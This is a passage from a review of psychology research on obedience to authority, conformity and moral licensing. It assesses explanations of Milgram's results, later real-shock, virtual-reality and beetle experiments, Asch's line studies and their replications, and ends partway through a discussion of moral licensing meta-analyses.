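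| Engaged followership | They identify with the science he represents | People go further when the science seems more worthwhile |
| Fear of confrontation | They dread defying him to his face | Obedience falls when people can stop without a clash |
| Gradual escalation | Each shock is only slightly stronger than the last | Obedience falls when the steps are larger |

Milgram collected data that can test his own explanation, the agentic state. After the session, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that people who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, while obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Milgram's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but people who saw themselves as mere instruments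 should have assigned far more responsibility to the experimenter.

Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, reply that people may blame themselves afterwards for something they did not feel responsible for at the time. That is possible, but people could also blame themselves less in hindsight, since someone who regrets an act has good reason to blame the person who told them to do it. Grzyb and Dolinski's own teaching experiment, which was meant to make people feel more responsible and so less obedient, produced too few refusals to settle the matter.

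Critics also point to the prods. Only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order, and Grzyb and Dolinski say that it always led to refusal, whereas the milder prods generally worked. If participants saw themselves as instruments of someone else's will, a direct order should have worked best. But in Milgram's script, the fourth prod came only after the other three had failed. When the experimenter followed the script, he used this prod only on the most resistant people, so it would probably have done badly whatever its wording.

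Grzyb and Dolinski offer two other defences. The first is that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command. This is plausible, and *Obedience without orders* even proposes a definition of obedience that does not require direct orders. The second is that the fourth prod provoked people because it broke a promise that they could withdraw at any time. Burger's procedure and the Polish ones included that promise. But in Milgram's account of his first experiment, the experimenter promised only that participants could keep their payment whatever happened.

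Just under 60 per cent of the obedient participants said at least once in the interviews that they had been following instructions, which gives the theory some support. *Just following orders* (2017), another analysis of the taped interviews, cautions against taking such remarks as reports of what participants had been thinking. The interviewer was pressing them to account for what they had done, and saying that they had followed instructions is a good defence whether or not it is true.

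Milgram also thought that people in the agentic state become so absorbed in the authority's wishes that they lose sight of the consequences. Yet refusals peaked at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, which shows that many participants were listening to him. The recordings of those who obeyed are more ambiguous. Obedient participants skipped the voltage announcement, which Milgram had intended as a reminder of how strong the shocks were becoming, more often than the others did. They may have been absorbed in the task, as he supposed, or trying not to think about a danger they fully understood.

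### Engaged followership

In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith proposed that people who carry out harmful instructions are active followers who identify with a leader and work towards his goals. In Milgram's laboratory, the goal was scientific knowledge. On this view, participants could be distressed about the learner and still think that continuing was right.

In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested whether people go further for a science with more prestige. They could not ask anyone to give shocks, so they used an unpleasant online task. Participants saw thirty photographs of groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in the park, and had to choose from a list of insulting words to describe each group. They could press a "Stop Study" button at any point. In a pilot, 28 people rated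 their willingness to insult the family at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first study, of 198 postgraduates, those who thought they were helping neuroscientists completed 22.8 trials on average, against 18.1 for those who thought they were helping social scientists. The effect size was 0.49, which is medium by Cohen's standard. Participants also went further for neuroscience in the second study, of 396 people, but not in the third, of 382. Birney and colleagues suggest that social science had gained prestige by late 2020, when governments were relying on it to control COVID-19. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. In the fourth study, people who thought the research was more typical of science also found it more worthwhile and trusted the researchers more, and these attitudes were linked to completing more trials. Because the study was correlational,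 it cannot show that the attitudes kept people going.

Two positive results out of three experiments moderately support a claim about unpleasant online tasks, but only weakly support one about obedience in Milgram's experiments. Grzyb and Dolinski object that an earlier online study often cited for the theory involved no harm, no moral dilemma and no real pressure from an authority. The objection applies to these experiments too, because choosing an insulting word for a photograph of strangers is distasteful but doesn't involve hearing a victim scream. When Grzyb and colleagues used a shock generator and told some participants that the research was only a marketing test, obedience was just as high.

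In another test, which compared the versions of Milgram's experiment, followership theorists asked people to estimate how strongly a participant in each version would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where these people expected more identification with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that social psychologists estimated more identification with the learner than with the experimenter in the baseline version, yet 62.5 per cent of participants obeyed. This exception does not cancel a correlation across many versions, but it is awkward because the baseline is the most important result for the theory to explain.

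The recordings are a more serious difficulty for the idea that people obeyed because they were committed to the study. Participants who went to 450 volts followed the memory test procedure less carefully than those who refused, whereas the most committed people should have followed it most carefully. In the interviews, fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 people interviewed used the words "science" or "scientific".

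Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, give two replies. One is that participants had to defend themselves in the interviews against an implied accusation of wrongdoing, which was a poor occasion for praising science. In the surveys that Milgram posted to them later, many praised it freely, and Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *'Happy to have been of service'*, consider participants' happiness at having taken part the most striking feature of the answers. But by then Milgram had explained the real purpose of the study, and people who had just learned that they had hurt nobody were free to be proud of helping. An appeal to science would also have been a respectable defence in the interviews, if participants had thought of it.

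Their other reply is that participants repeatedly said they had trusted the experimenter, and that such trust is itself a sign of shared identity. This reply makes the theory harder to test. Passengers trust a pilot to land safely without identifying with the airline, so trust supports the theory only if it comes from identification with science. Birney and colleagues looked for such a connection in their first study. Participants in the neuroscience group trusted scientists slightly more, but there was no statistically significant evidence, at the usual 95 per cent level, that trust explained why they completed more trials. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, accept followership as one of several explanations that fit the evidence, but doubt that it operated as widely as Haslam and Reicher believe. Followership may best explain the behaviour of the quarter who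 mentioned the experiment's importance.

### Fear of confrontation and gradual escalation

The other two explanations do not require participants to believe in anything. Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that sorted the versions of his experiment by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. In the versions where it did, 54.61 per cent of participants on average continued to the end, compared with 11.25 per cent in the others.

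This difference is one of the largest in the literature, but factors other than confrontation could have contributed to it. For example, people could avoid a clash when the experimenter left the room, but his authority was also more distant. They could also avoid one when he let them choose the shock level, but then he had given no order to increase the shocks. The absence of specific orders had the largest effect of any feature in the regression by Haslam and colleagues, so it may account for much of the difference. To separate the effect of confrontation from the effect of orders, a researcher would need to keep the orders the same and give people a discreet way to stop.

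The recordings fit the confrontation theory rather well. Kaposi found that participants left as soon as they thought the experimenter was being rude. Someone afraid of being rude might find it easier to refuse a man who had been rude first, whereas "Please continue" gave participants nothing to take offence at. Fear of causing a scene could also explain why people who clearly wanted to stop asked the experimenter for permission, as Prozi did when he urged the experimenter to look in on the learner.

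Gradual escalation is the idea that small steps leave no obvious place to stop. The first shock is a mild signal that the learner has made a mistake, each later one is only 15 volts stronger, and a person who has just given 300 volts needs a reason to object to 315. According to Russell, Milgram deliberately added features to bind people to the task, including the small steps and the $4.50 payment. About one in ten obedient participants told the interviewer that they had been keeping their side of a contract. In a pilot study where participants could neither see nor hear the learner, virtually everyone went to the last switch. Uninterrupted escalation could explain this result, but so could the lack of any sign that something was wrong.

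Milgram never varied the size of the steps between shocks, so his data contain no direct test of whether gradual escalation increased obedience. Most people who passed 150 volts in the version Burger copied went on to 450. Each shock may have committed them to the next, but the most reluctant participants had already left by then, and those who remained might have gone just as far if the steps had been larger. Escalation also cannot explain why obedience ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody in versions that used the same machine. A proper test would start some participants at 15 volts and others at 300, and compare how many in each group agreed to give the 300-volt shock.

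## Obedience experiments with real shocks or virtual victims

Milgram's critics and defenders still disagree about whether his participants believed the shocks were real, and the tapes are unlikely to settle this. Some newer experiments avoid the problem by using real but mild shocks, which the recipient has agreed to receive. Others use a computer-generated victim, so everyone knows that no one feels pain.

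### Real shocks between volunteers

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, tests volunteers in pairs. One starts as the agent, who gives the shocks, and the other as the victim, and they swap roles halfway through. Almost all have heard of Milgram and many expect a trick, so Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, let the volunteers decide who would start in which role and had them sign their consent forms in front of each other. She raised each person's current until they called it painful and asked whether they could cope with a hundred such shocks. Several volunteers said they believed her only when she let them choose a role or when they felt the first shock.

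The agent sits alone, wearing headphones and watching a live video of the victim's hand. On each of 96 trials, a voice says either "give a shock" or "don't give a shock", and the agent presses one of two buttons. Sixty-four of the orders are to give a shock, and each shock delivered makes the hand twitch visibly. The shocks never get stronger, and an agent who disobeys simply hears the next order.

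Caspar tested 180 volunteers, 30 in each of six variants. In some variants agents received a reason for following the orders, in some they received €0.05 for every shock, and in some they had a second block of trials in which they could do as they liked. The last column of the table gives the number of people who said afterwards that they had deliberately disobeyed.

| Reason given | Paid per shock | Free-choice block | Disobeyed |
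|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23 of 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 24 of 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 of 30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13 of 30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 of 30 |

Giving volunteers a reason for the shocks reduced refusals from 43 to 20 per cent of orders. Paying them reduced refusals from 45 to 25 per cent, although a volunteer who obeyed every order earned only €3.20. The procedure does not deceive volunteers about the pain, but the reason they heard was a cover story about measuring muscle activity, and the voice in the headphones was a recording with intercom noise added.

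Across all six variants, volunteers refused about 32 per cent of the orders to shock. Only 108 people disobeyed, so those who did must have refused about half of their orders on average. Milgram's procedure could not detect partial refusal, because the session ended when a participant held to a refusal. Some of Caspar's volunteers may have been weighing the victim's pain against their earnings, since those who cared more about the money refused less often.

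The free-choice block provides the baseline that Milgram's main experiments lacked. The 120 volunteers who had a free-choice block gave a shock on 32 per cent of trials when they were free to choose, and on 68 per cent when the voice told them to. Orders therefore roughly doubled how often the same people gave shocks, which they knew from their own experience were painful.

### Why refusal rates vary so much

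Before this study, Caspar had tested about 800 people in similar experiments, and only 27 had disobeyed. Of these, 21 wanted to spare the victim, three did the opposite of whatever they were told, and three gave shocks after being told not to. She found such rare disobedience hard to study, so she designed the 2021 variants to produce more of it. Neither the 3 per cent in her earlier work nor the 60 per cent in the later study is a general rate of disobedience.

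It isn't clear which of her changes increased disobedience. She moved the experimenter out of the agent's room, but that is not enough by itself. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), agents in a brain scanner also received recorded orders, and they disobeyed an average of 1.4 times in 48 trials. *When the brain says “No!”* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024) adapted the newer procedure for a scanner, and nobody in its pilot studies disobeyed. Participants seem to have thought that refusing would spoil the data.

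In another scanner study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) told participants that they did not have to follow the instructions. Belgian officer cadets still disobeyed less often than civilians. Military training may explain this, but the two groups also had different incentives. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, whereas cadets, who are not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, had to give theirs to a charity or other organisation of their choice, so sparing the victim reduced their donation. Both scanner studies reintroduced deception, since the victim was an actor and the researchers secretly lowered the shocks until they no longer hurt.

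A comparison between countries found an even larger difference. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested 144 students of Rwandan descent, all born after the 1994 genocide. Those living in Belgium refused 36 per cent of the orders to shock, while those in Rwanda refused less than 4 per cent. Ten of the 72 students in Rwanda refused at least once.

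Caspar cited an early version of this result as her main evidence that the procedure reflects obedience outside the laboratory, because scholars had named deference to authority as a factor in the genocide. This is weak support, because the students were not alive in 1994 and the two groups differed in more than their attitude to authority. They lived under different political systems, and the white woman who gave the orders may have seemed a different kind of authority in each country. The 2022 paper advises against using the results to predict real-life behaviour.

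### The feeling of control under orders

If Milgram was right about the agentic state, people who obey should stop feeling that their actions are their own. People's accounts of their own obedience may be self-serving, so Caspar and her co-workers use an indirect measure called temporal binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter after a voluntary movement than after an involuntary one, so researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign that someone feels less in control.

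In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) applied this measure while an experimenter stood beside the agent. Agents could earn money by shocking their partner or taking their partner's money. Their average estimate was 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they acted on orders, which was close to the estimate for passive movements. A second experiment found a similar gap, and scalp electrodes recorded a weaker brain response to the tone when agents acted on orders. Agents rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they followed orders.

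The effect was much the same whether the order was to harm the partner or to leave them alone, so the measure may reflect what it is like to follow any instruction. If so, the result supports Milgram less than it appears to and shows little about how people bring themselves to do wrong.

Later studies found smaller effects or none. In the scanner study by Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, orders had no average effect on the time estimates, although ratings of responsibility fell by more than half. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues ran an online version, reported in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* (2024), in which participants could take money from someone else and never swapped roles. Estimates were about 21 milliseconds longer under orders, a difference roughly a third the size of the original. The other person did not exist, and the researchers did not check whether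 participants thought the person was real. In the study of Rwandan students, more than half the participants could not tell the delays apart well enough for their estimates to be usable. Among the rest, the estimates did not reliably predict who refused.

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested whether obedience transfers the feeling of control to the person in charge, who would then feel more of it. They added a third volunteer, the commander, who told the agent what to do. As measured by time estimates, the feeling of control fell both in the agents who received orders and in the commanders who gave them.

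Götz and colleagues found little sign that obedient people feel less responsible. Their experimenter told participants to shred live beetles in a coffee grinder, but a hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people complied, compared with 7 of the 22 he reminded that the decision was theirs. In the second, the figures were 22 of 31 and 11 of 30. Those who complied in the second experiment felt highly responsible, more so for the beetles than for the coffee beans they had ground earlier. The experimenter's demand did not significantly reduce this feeling.

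The difference from Caspar's ratings may come from how the researchers asked. Her volunteers rated a free block and an ordered block in the same session, which invites comparison, whereas each person in the beetle study had only one condition. People clearly feel less responsible for an ordered act than for a free one when they compare the two. It is much less certain that they feel this way while obeying, or that the feeling makes them obey.

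### Virtual victims and professional actors

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a virtual woman as the learner, seated behind a window in a projected room. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her, and she protested more and more as the shocks grew stronger. Another eleven received her answers only as text, without protests. The experimenter told anyone who hesitated that it was best for the experiment to continue but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

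All eleven people in the text group gave the full twenty shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who saw the learner. The true rate of refusal was probably a little higher, because the researchers excluded one person who had stopped after five shocks. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. Near the end, when the learner stared without answering, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. It is impossible to tell whether the groups differed because one could see the learner or because she had protested.

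These reactions weaken the argument that Milgram's participants must have believed in the shocks because they were so distressed that they trembled and laughed nervously. Slater's participants knew that nobody was suffering, yet their heart rates rose, some giggled nervously, and some had to keep reminding themselves that the woman was not real. Their distress was, however, milder than that of Milgram's participants.

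*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) reports a second virtual experiment, in which only 6 of 40 students withdrew. The students tended to read the correct answer more loudly than the wrong ones, apparently to help the learner, and did so more than a control group who read the same words to an empty room. This counts against Milgram's idea that obedient people stop paying attention to the victim. It also shows that people can act on their concern for a victim without refusing to harm him, since most of these students tried to help the learner and still shocked him.

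In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) used fourteen professional actors to try to keep the full drama of Milgram's original experiments. Each actor developed a character with a film director, then played that character in what they knew only as a psychology experiment. The sessions restaged five of Milgram's versions on a set that copied his laboratory. Every actor went to at least 195 volts. The average was 301 volts, compared with 345 in the matching versions from the 1960s. Nine of the ten actors who heard the fourth prod stopped there.

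The actors also tended to go further in the versions where Milgram's participants had gone further, with a correlation of 0.59. But there were only fourteen actors, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.85, and four of the five versions had only one or two actors each. Even in a larger sample, actors' behaviour may show how a convincing character would act rather than how a person would, because actors are good at sensing what a scene requires, and a refusal after mounting protests makes a good scene.

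### Whether this is the obedience Milgram studied

Volunteers in Caspar's original procedure know the shocks are real, but they can still trust her to keep everyone safe, as Milgram's may have trusted Yale, and they are right to. Of the seventy who explained why they had obeyed, 17 said that the shocks caused no real problem because she had matched them to what the person could bear. One said they had inflicted only what they would have accepted themselves. This would sound like an excuse from one of Milgram's participants, but it is a reasonable moral argument here because the victim had agreed to the pain, which did no lasting damage, and had already had a turn at giving the shocks or would get one later.

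Many participants also seem to have seen little wrong with the shocks. In the first experiment of 2016, agents who could choose freely shocked their partners on about half of the trials for a small payment. Most of Caspar's 2021 volunteers reported no negative feelings about giving shocks. Many of the shocks in her laboratory therefore do not count as obedience in the stricter sense of acting against one's own values.

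The very low refusal rates in some of the experiments with real shocks therefore show a readiness to follow a researcher's instructions when the harm to the other person is small and agreed in advance. This is milder than the obedience Milgram studied, so the rates do not confirm his figures. In virtual reality experiments, only the participants themselves can suffer, so high compliance may mean that people will put up with discomfort to finish what they agreed to do.

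The newer work supports Milgram more strongly on the influence of circumstances. People were more willing to cause pain they knew was real when they were given an order, a stated purpose or a few cents. No ethics committee will let researchers use real shocks to test whether these influences would work as well when the harm is severe and the victim begs to be released.

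## Conformity to a group

In the best-known experiments on conformity, which involve no shocks and no victim, people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth while the rest of the group give the wrong answer out loud. The group's answers put pressure on people's commitment to report truthfully what they see.

### Asch's line task

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch tested 123 male students at three American colleges. Each student joined a group, usually of seven to nine others, for what he thought was a test of visual judgement. The others were confederates, students secretly working for the experimenter. They left him the second-to-last seat, so he heard all but one of them answer before his turn.

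The experimenter set two cards at the front of the classroom, one with a single line and one with three numbered lines, and asked each person to call out the number of the matching line. On the first two trials everyone gave the right answer. On the third, the line to match was 3 inches long, and every confederate chose one of 3¾ inches. The confederates agreed on a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials, choosing lines ¾ inch to 1¾ inches too long or too short. They answered correctly on the other six to seem trustworthy. They had instructions not to argue or act surprised, and the experimenter noted every answer without comment.

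The task was easy, and 35 of the 37 students who judged the same lines without a group made no mistakes. Students facing the confederates gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of the 12 critical trials, and 94 of the 123 did so at least once. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, a magazine article on the research, Asch (1955) found it worrying that intelligent, well-meaning young people were willing to "call white black". But nearly two thirds of the critical answers were correct, and in his longer report he concluded that the lines themselves had influenced the students more than the majority had.

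The average describes few of the students well. Twenty-nine never gave in, 35 gave in at least eight times, and six gave in every time. Unlike Milgram's counts, these figures can show whether individuals differ consistently, because each student faced the group twelve times. If every student had had the same 36.8 per cent chance of erring on each trial, the chance of getting through all twelve without an error would have been:

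0.632¹² ≈ 0.004

If all 123 students had been equally likely to conform on every trial, the expected number who never conformed would be about 0.5. The actual number was 29, so the students clearly differed from one another, at least during the twenty-minute session.

Some of this consistency may arise because a student who has just denied what he saw finds it awkward to start telling the truth. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students judge one series of lines in plain view and another from memory, which was harder. Those who began with the memory series averaged 5.7 errors across both series, compared with 4.1 for those who began with the visible series. After giving way when they were unsure, students seem to have given way more readily when they could see the answer.

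### Normative and informational influence

Deutsch and Gerard proposed that groups influence people in two ways. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, usually because one wants their acceptance or fears their ridicule. Informational influence means taking what others say as evidence about the world. The difference is important for a study of moral commitments because a student who gives the group's wrong answer, thinking eight people are more likely to be right than he is, is still being honest, while one who repeats an answer he knows to be false is not.

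In interviews after the sessions, some students who had yielded told Asch that they had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others suspected that everyone was just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Everyone who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which fits Milgram's view that people play down a group's influence on them. Other students came to believe that the majority was right but still reported what they saw, because they thought that was their job. Nearly all the participants told Asch that independence was better than conformity, so few of those who yielded can have done so because they believed in conforming.

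Private answers help separate normative from informational influence. When answers are private, a person cannot lose the group's acceptance by disagreeing, so any remaining errors probably come from informational influence. According to a textbook from Macmillan, Asch's participants almost never followed the group when they heard the others' answers but wrote down their own in private. This suggests that the group's influence was mostly normative.

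Deutsch and Gerard put some students in separate booths, where each saw the supposed answers of three others as lights on a panel and replied by pressing a button. These students made an average of 5.92 errors on 24 critical trials, compared with 7.08 for students who sat face to face with three confederates. Deutsch and Gerard thought that the errors in the booths showed informational influence. However, many of the students in the booths had not realised that they were anonymous, and all of them had reason to think that their answers lit up on the other panels, so some may still have been trying to fit in.

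Their clearest evidence for normative influence came from offering a prize for group accuracy. They told some of the students in booths that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win tickets to a Broadway play. Errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47 out of 24, although the samples were small. Seven of the 15 students said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others. Sharing a goal had made students less willing to contradict the group, even though the goal was accuracy.

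Students in the booths conformed less when they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. Errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37 when they wrote on paper, even though they didn't sign the sheets and threw them away afterwards, but only to 3.90 when they wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each trial. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students who wrote on paper felt that somebody might see their answers.

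### The effect of one dissenter

Asch also varied the number of confederates and broke their unanimity. The table gives the share of critical answers that were wrong.

| The others in the room | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Seven opponents | 37.1% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, and one dissenter who is even further from the truth | 9% |
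| A majority, and one partner who tells the truth | About a quarter of the usual rate |

Opponents beyond the third added little pressure. A single truthful partner removed most of the pressure, and the remaining errors came to roughly 9 per cent. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, gives the figure as 5 per cent. Participants felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he had made them independent.

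The most informative case is the dissenter who was more wrong than the majority. He gave no support to the right answer, but participants still gave it far more often. He may have relieved normative pressure by showing that a person could disagree without anything bad happening. He may also have made the majority weaker evidence by showing that people in the room misjudged lines. A dissenter who chose a line closer to the truth than the majority's helped less. He reduced the majority's effect by only about a third, and participants' errors became milder.

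A truthful partner stopped protecting participants from group pressure once he joined the majority. During the first six trials, while the partner answered truthfully, 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. After he joined the majority, participants yielded about as often as people who had been alone from the start, so their practice in resisting the group had helped them little. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

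Asch's partner supported the participant on every trial, which may be why he helped more than the lone dissenter in Burger's obedience experiment.

### Repetitions since the 1950s

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments from 17 countries that used a line task like Asch's, with a total of 4,627 participants. The average error rate was 29 per cent, and 25 per cent in the studies that copied Asch most closely, so his own figure is on the high side. The average effect size was large, at 0.92. They searched doctoral dissertations as well as journals, which gives some protection against publication bias.

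Error rates in individual studies ranged from zero to 60 per cent. Conformity was higher in countries whose people put the group's goals before their own, and in the American studies it was lower when the majority belonged to a different group from the participant. It also declined in the United States after the 1950s, by about 0.08 standard deviations per decade after Bond and Smith adjusted for differences in method. Whether the majority would learn the participant's answer made no significant difference. This counts against a purely normative explanation, but only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority.

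Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. The students followed them 33 per cent of the time. In a second group, which received one franc for each correct answer, the figure was 25 per cent. A larger payment might have had more effect. The results are not exactly comparable with Asch's, because some of the lines were hard to tell apart and no control group judged them alone. Error rates ranged from 10 to 47 per cent depending on the trial.

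The confederates then answered five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. They said yes in front of some students and no in front of others. When the group favoured more power for the unions, 72 per cent of students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when it did not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38 per cent.

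The gap of 38 percentage points comes from students who would have followed the group whichever answer it gave. Each of them already agreed with one of the two possible groups, so only the other group would have changed their answer. If students' own views lay somewhere between the two results, a single group moved about 19 per cent of students, on average, away from what they would have said alone. The questions were also mild, and many students may never have thought about them. Experiments with more serious questions have found similar results, though with smaller samples. Franzen and Mader cite a 1950s experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which 19 per cent of people judging alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, but 58 per cent agreed under group pressure.

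Franzen and Mader also looked for traits that predict resistance to the group. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval were not reliably related to the number of errors in the sample as a whole. Only openness, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, was associated with less conformity. They measured openness with just two questions and say the result needs to be replicated. An earlier study they review found no link with openness, but more conformity among agreeable and conscientious people. Elms had similar trouble using personality tests to distinguish Milgram's obedient participants from the defiant ones. People differ in how they respond to a group, but nobody has a good way to identify the independent ones in advance.

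### Group pressure on moral judgements

People who are unsure how long a line is can reasonably consult others, since there is a correct answer. Moral convictions might be harder to shift, since people regard them as part of who they are. In 2013, Kundu and Cummins tested this by having participants answer moral dilemmas aloud among confederates, and the participants' verdicts moved towards the group's. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura and two co-workers, 2024) describes this result and reports a similar experiment over Zoom.

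In the Zoom experiment, some of the 120 adult volunteers answered twelve dilemmas with only the experimenter present. The others answered after four confederates. On eight of the dilemmas, the confederates all gave the verdict that most people in earlier studies had rejected. In one, a doctor can save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. Nobody who answered alone approved, but 15 per cent did after hearing the confederates approve. In another, a clinic director can stop a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two other patients a couple of days of nausea. Approval was 5 per cent among those who answered alone and 23 per cent among those who answered after the group. The group could also make people more reluctant to do harm. Of those who answered alone, 78 per cent would break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing, compared with 62 per cent of those who had heard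 the group say no.

All eight verdicts moved towards the group, by about 14 percentage points on average, but only four of the shifts were statistically significant. With about sixty people in each condition, the experiment could easily miss a shift of ten points. The researchers had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral questions are harder than comparing lines, but they seem to have found less. On the three dilemmas where almost everyone answering alone rejected the confederates' verdict, 15 to 18 per cent of participants went along with the group, about half Asch's rate. People may hold moral convictions more firmly than judgements about lines, or strangers on a screen may exert less pressure than strangers in the same room.

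Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that judgements about moral norms, like those about social norms and decency, shifted most when other people were strongly present. According to Paruzel-Czachura and her co-workers, the effect disappeared when participants read the others' answers on a computer and typed their own. But *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) found conformity with no group in the room, when people saw invented statistics about how earlier participants had answered. They conformed strongly when the majority refused to sacrifice one person for several others, and little when it accepted the sacrifice. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people are reluctant to appear ready to sacrifice someone, perhaps because it would make them look like worse partners.

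The best way to test whether moral judgements resist group pressure more than other judgements is to compare them in the same people. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked 132 preschool children, aged about four, to judge moral rules, social conventions and the lengths of lines, first independently and then after watching two peers answer wrongly. The children conformed on all three, but more on conventions than on moral rules or line lengths.

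All these experiments on moral judgement measured what people said about a case. Nobody had to hurt a person, give up money or lose a friend. People may yield more in such studies than they would if they had to carry out the verdict, because agreeing with strangers about an imaginary patient has almost no consequences. Or they may yield less than they would among colleagues, who, unlike strangers on Zoom, can punish dissent for years. Paruzel-Czachura and her co-workers did not ask participants for their views again in private, so the people who approved of taking the man's organs may have changed their minds or just avoided an awkward moment. To find out how much groups change behaviour, researchers would have to give people something to lose. Milgram came closest when he had two fellow teachers urge the participant to continue the shocks, but the experimenter was also ordering him to continue.

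## Moral licensing: whether good conduct excuses later bad conduct

Unlike orders and group pressure, which come from other people, moral licensing starts with a person's own good conduct. If the effect is large, a recent good deed is a poor reason to trust someone. Psychologists have tested for the effect in well over a hundred experiments, and their estimates of its size have mostly shrunk as their methods have improved.

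### The founding experiments

In *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) gave participants a chance to show that they were not prejudiced. In the first experiment, people who could disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, participants chose someone for a job. Those for whom the best applicant was a woman or an African American were then more likely to prefer a man or a white person for another job.

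Participants who preferred a white man in the second choice were not necessarily prejudiced. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that the scenario made the workplace sound hostile to women or black people. These participants may have wanted to spare a woman or black person a miserable job.

In 2009, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin told participants that a study was about handwriting, and asked them to copy nine words and then use them in a short story about themselves. One group was given flattering words, another was given words such as "greedy" and "selfish", and a third was given neutral words such as "book" and "keys". Everyone could then pledge money to charity. People given flattering words pledged 0.62 standard deviations less than those given neutral words. In a similar experiment, participants imagined managing a factory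 and decided how often to run its costly pollution filters. Those given flattering words ran the filters less, by 0.59 standard deviations. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and both confidence intervals extended from slightly below zero to about 1.3.

Psychologists have proposed two explanations for such results. In the first, moral credits, a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves above the level they need to feel decent, so they can then do something they know is wrong and still feel decent. In the second, moral credentials, a record of good conduct makes the next act look innocent, even to the person doing it. A manager who has just hired a black applicant may prefer a white one for the next post and mistake this for an ordinary judgement about who fits the job.

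### The first repetitions

Irene Blanken and three co-workers repeated the handwriting experiments with 105 and then 150 Dutch students, and again online with 940 Americans. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) reports no licensing in any of the three. About half of the participants had not followed the instructions and wrote about somebody else or denied having the traits, but excluding them did not produce the effect either. When the researchers combined the original experiments with their own, the average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

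These failures cast more doubt on the writing task than on licensing in general. Ferguson and colleagues note that another team used the same task and found that flattering words made people more generous.

Monin and Miller's first experiment replicated more successfully. A collaboration of many laboratories repeated it with more than 3,000 people and found licensing, but the effect size was only 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. The replication did not reproduce the 2001 difference between male and female participants. Monin and Miller replied in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only the overall effect, not that difference.

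### How small studies produce large averages

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 participants, or roughly 40 in each of two groups, which is too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

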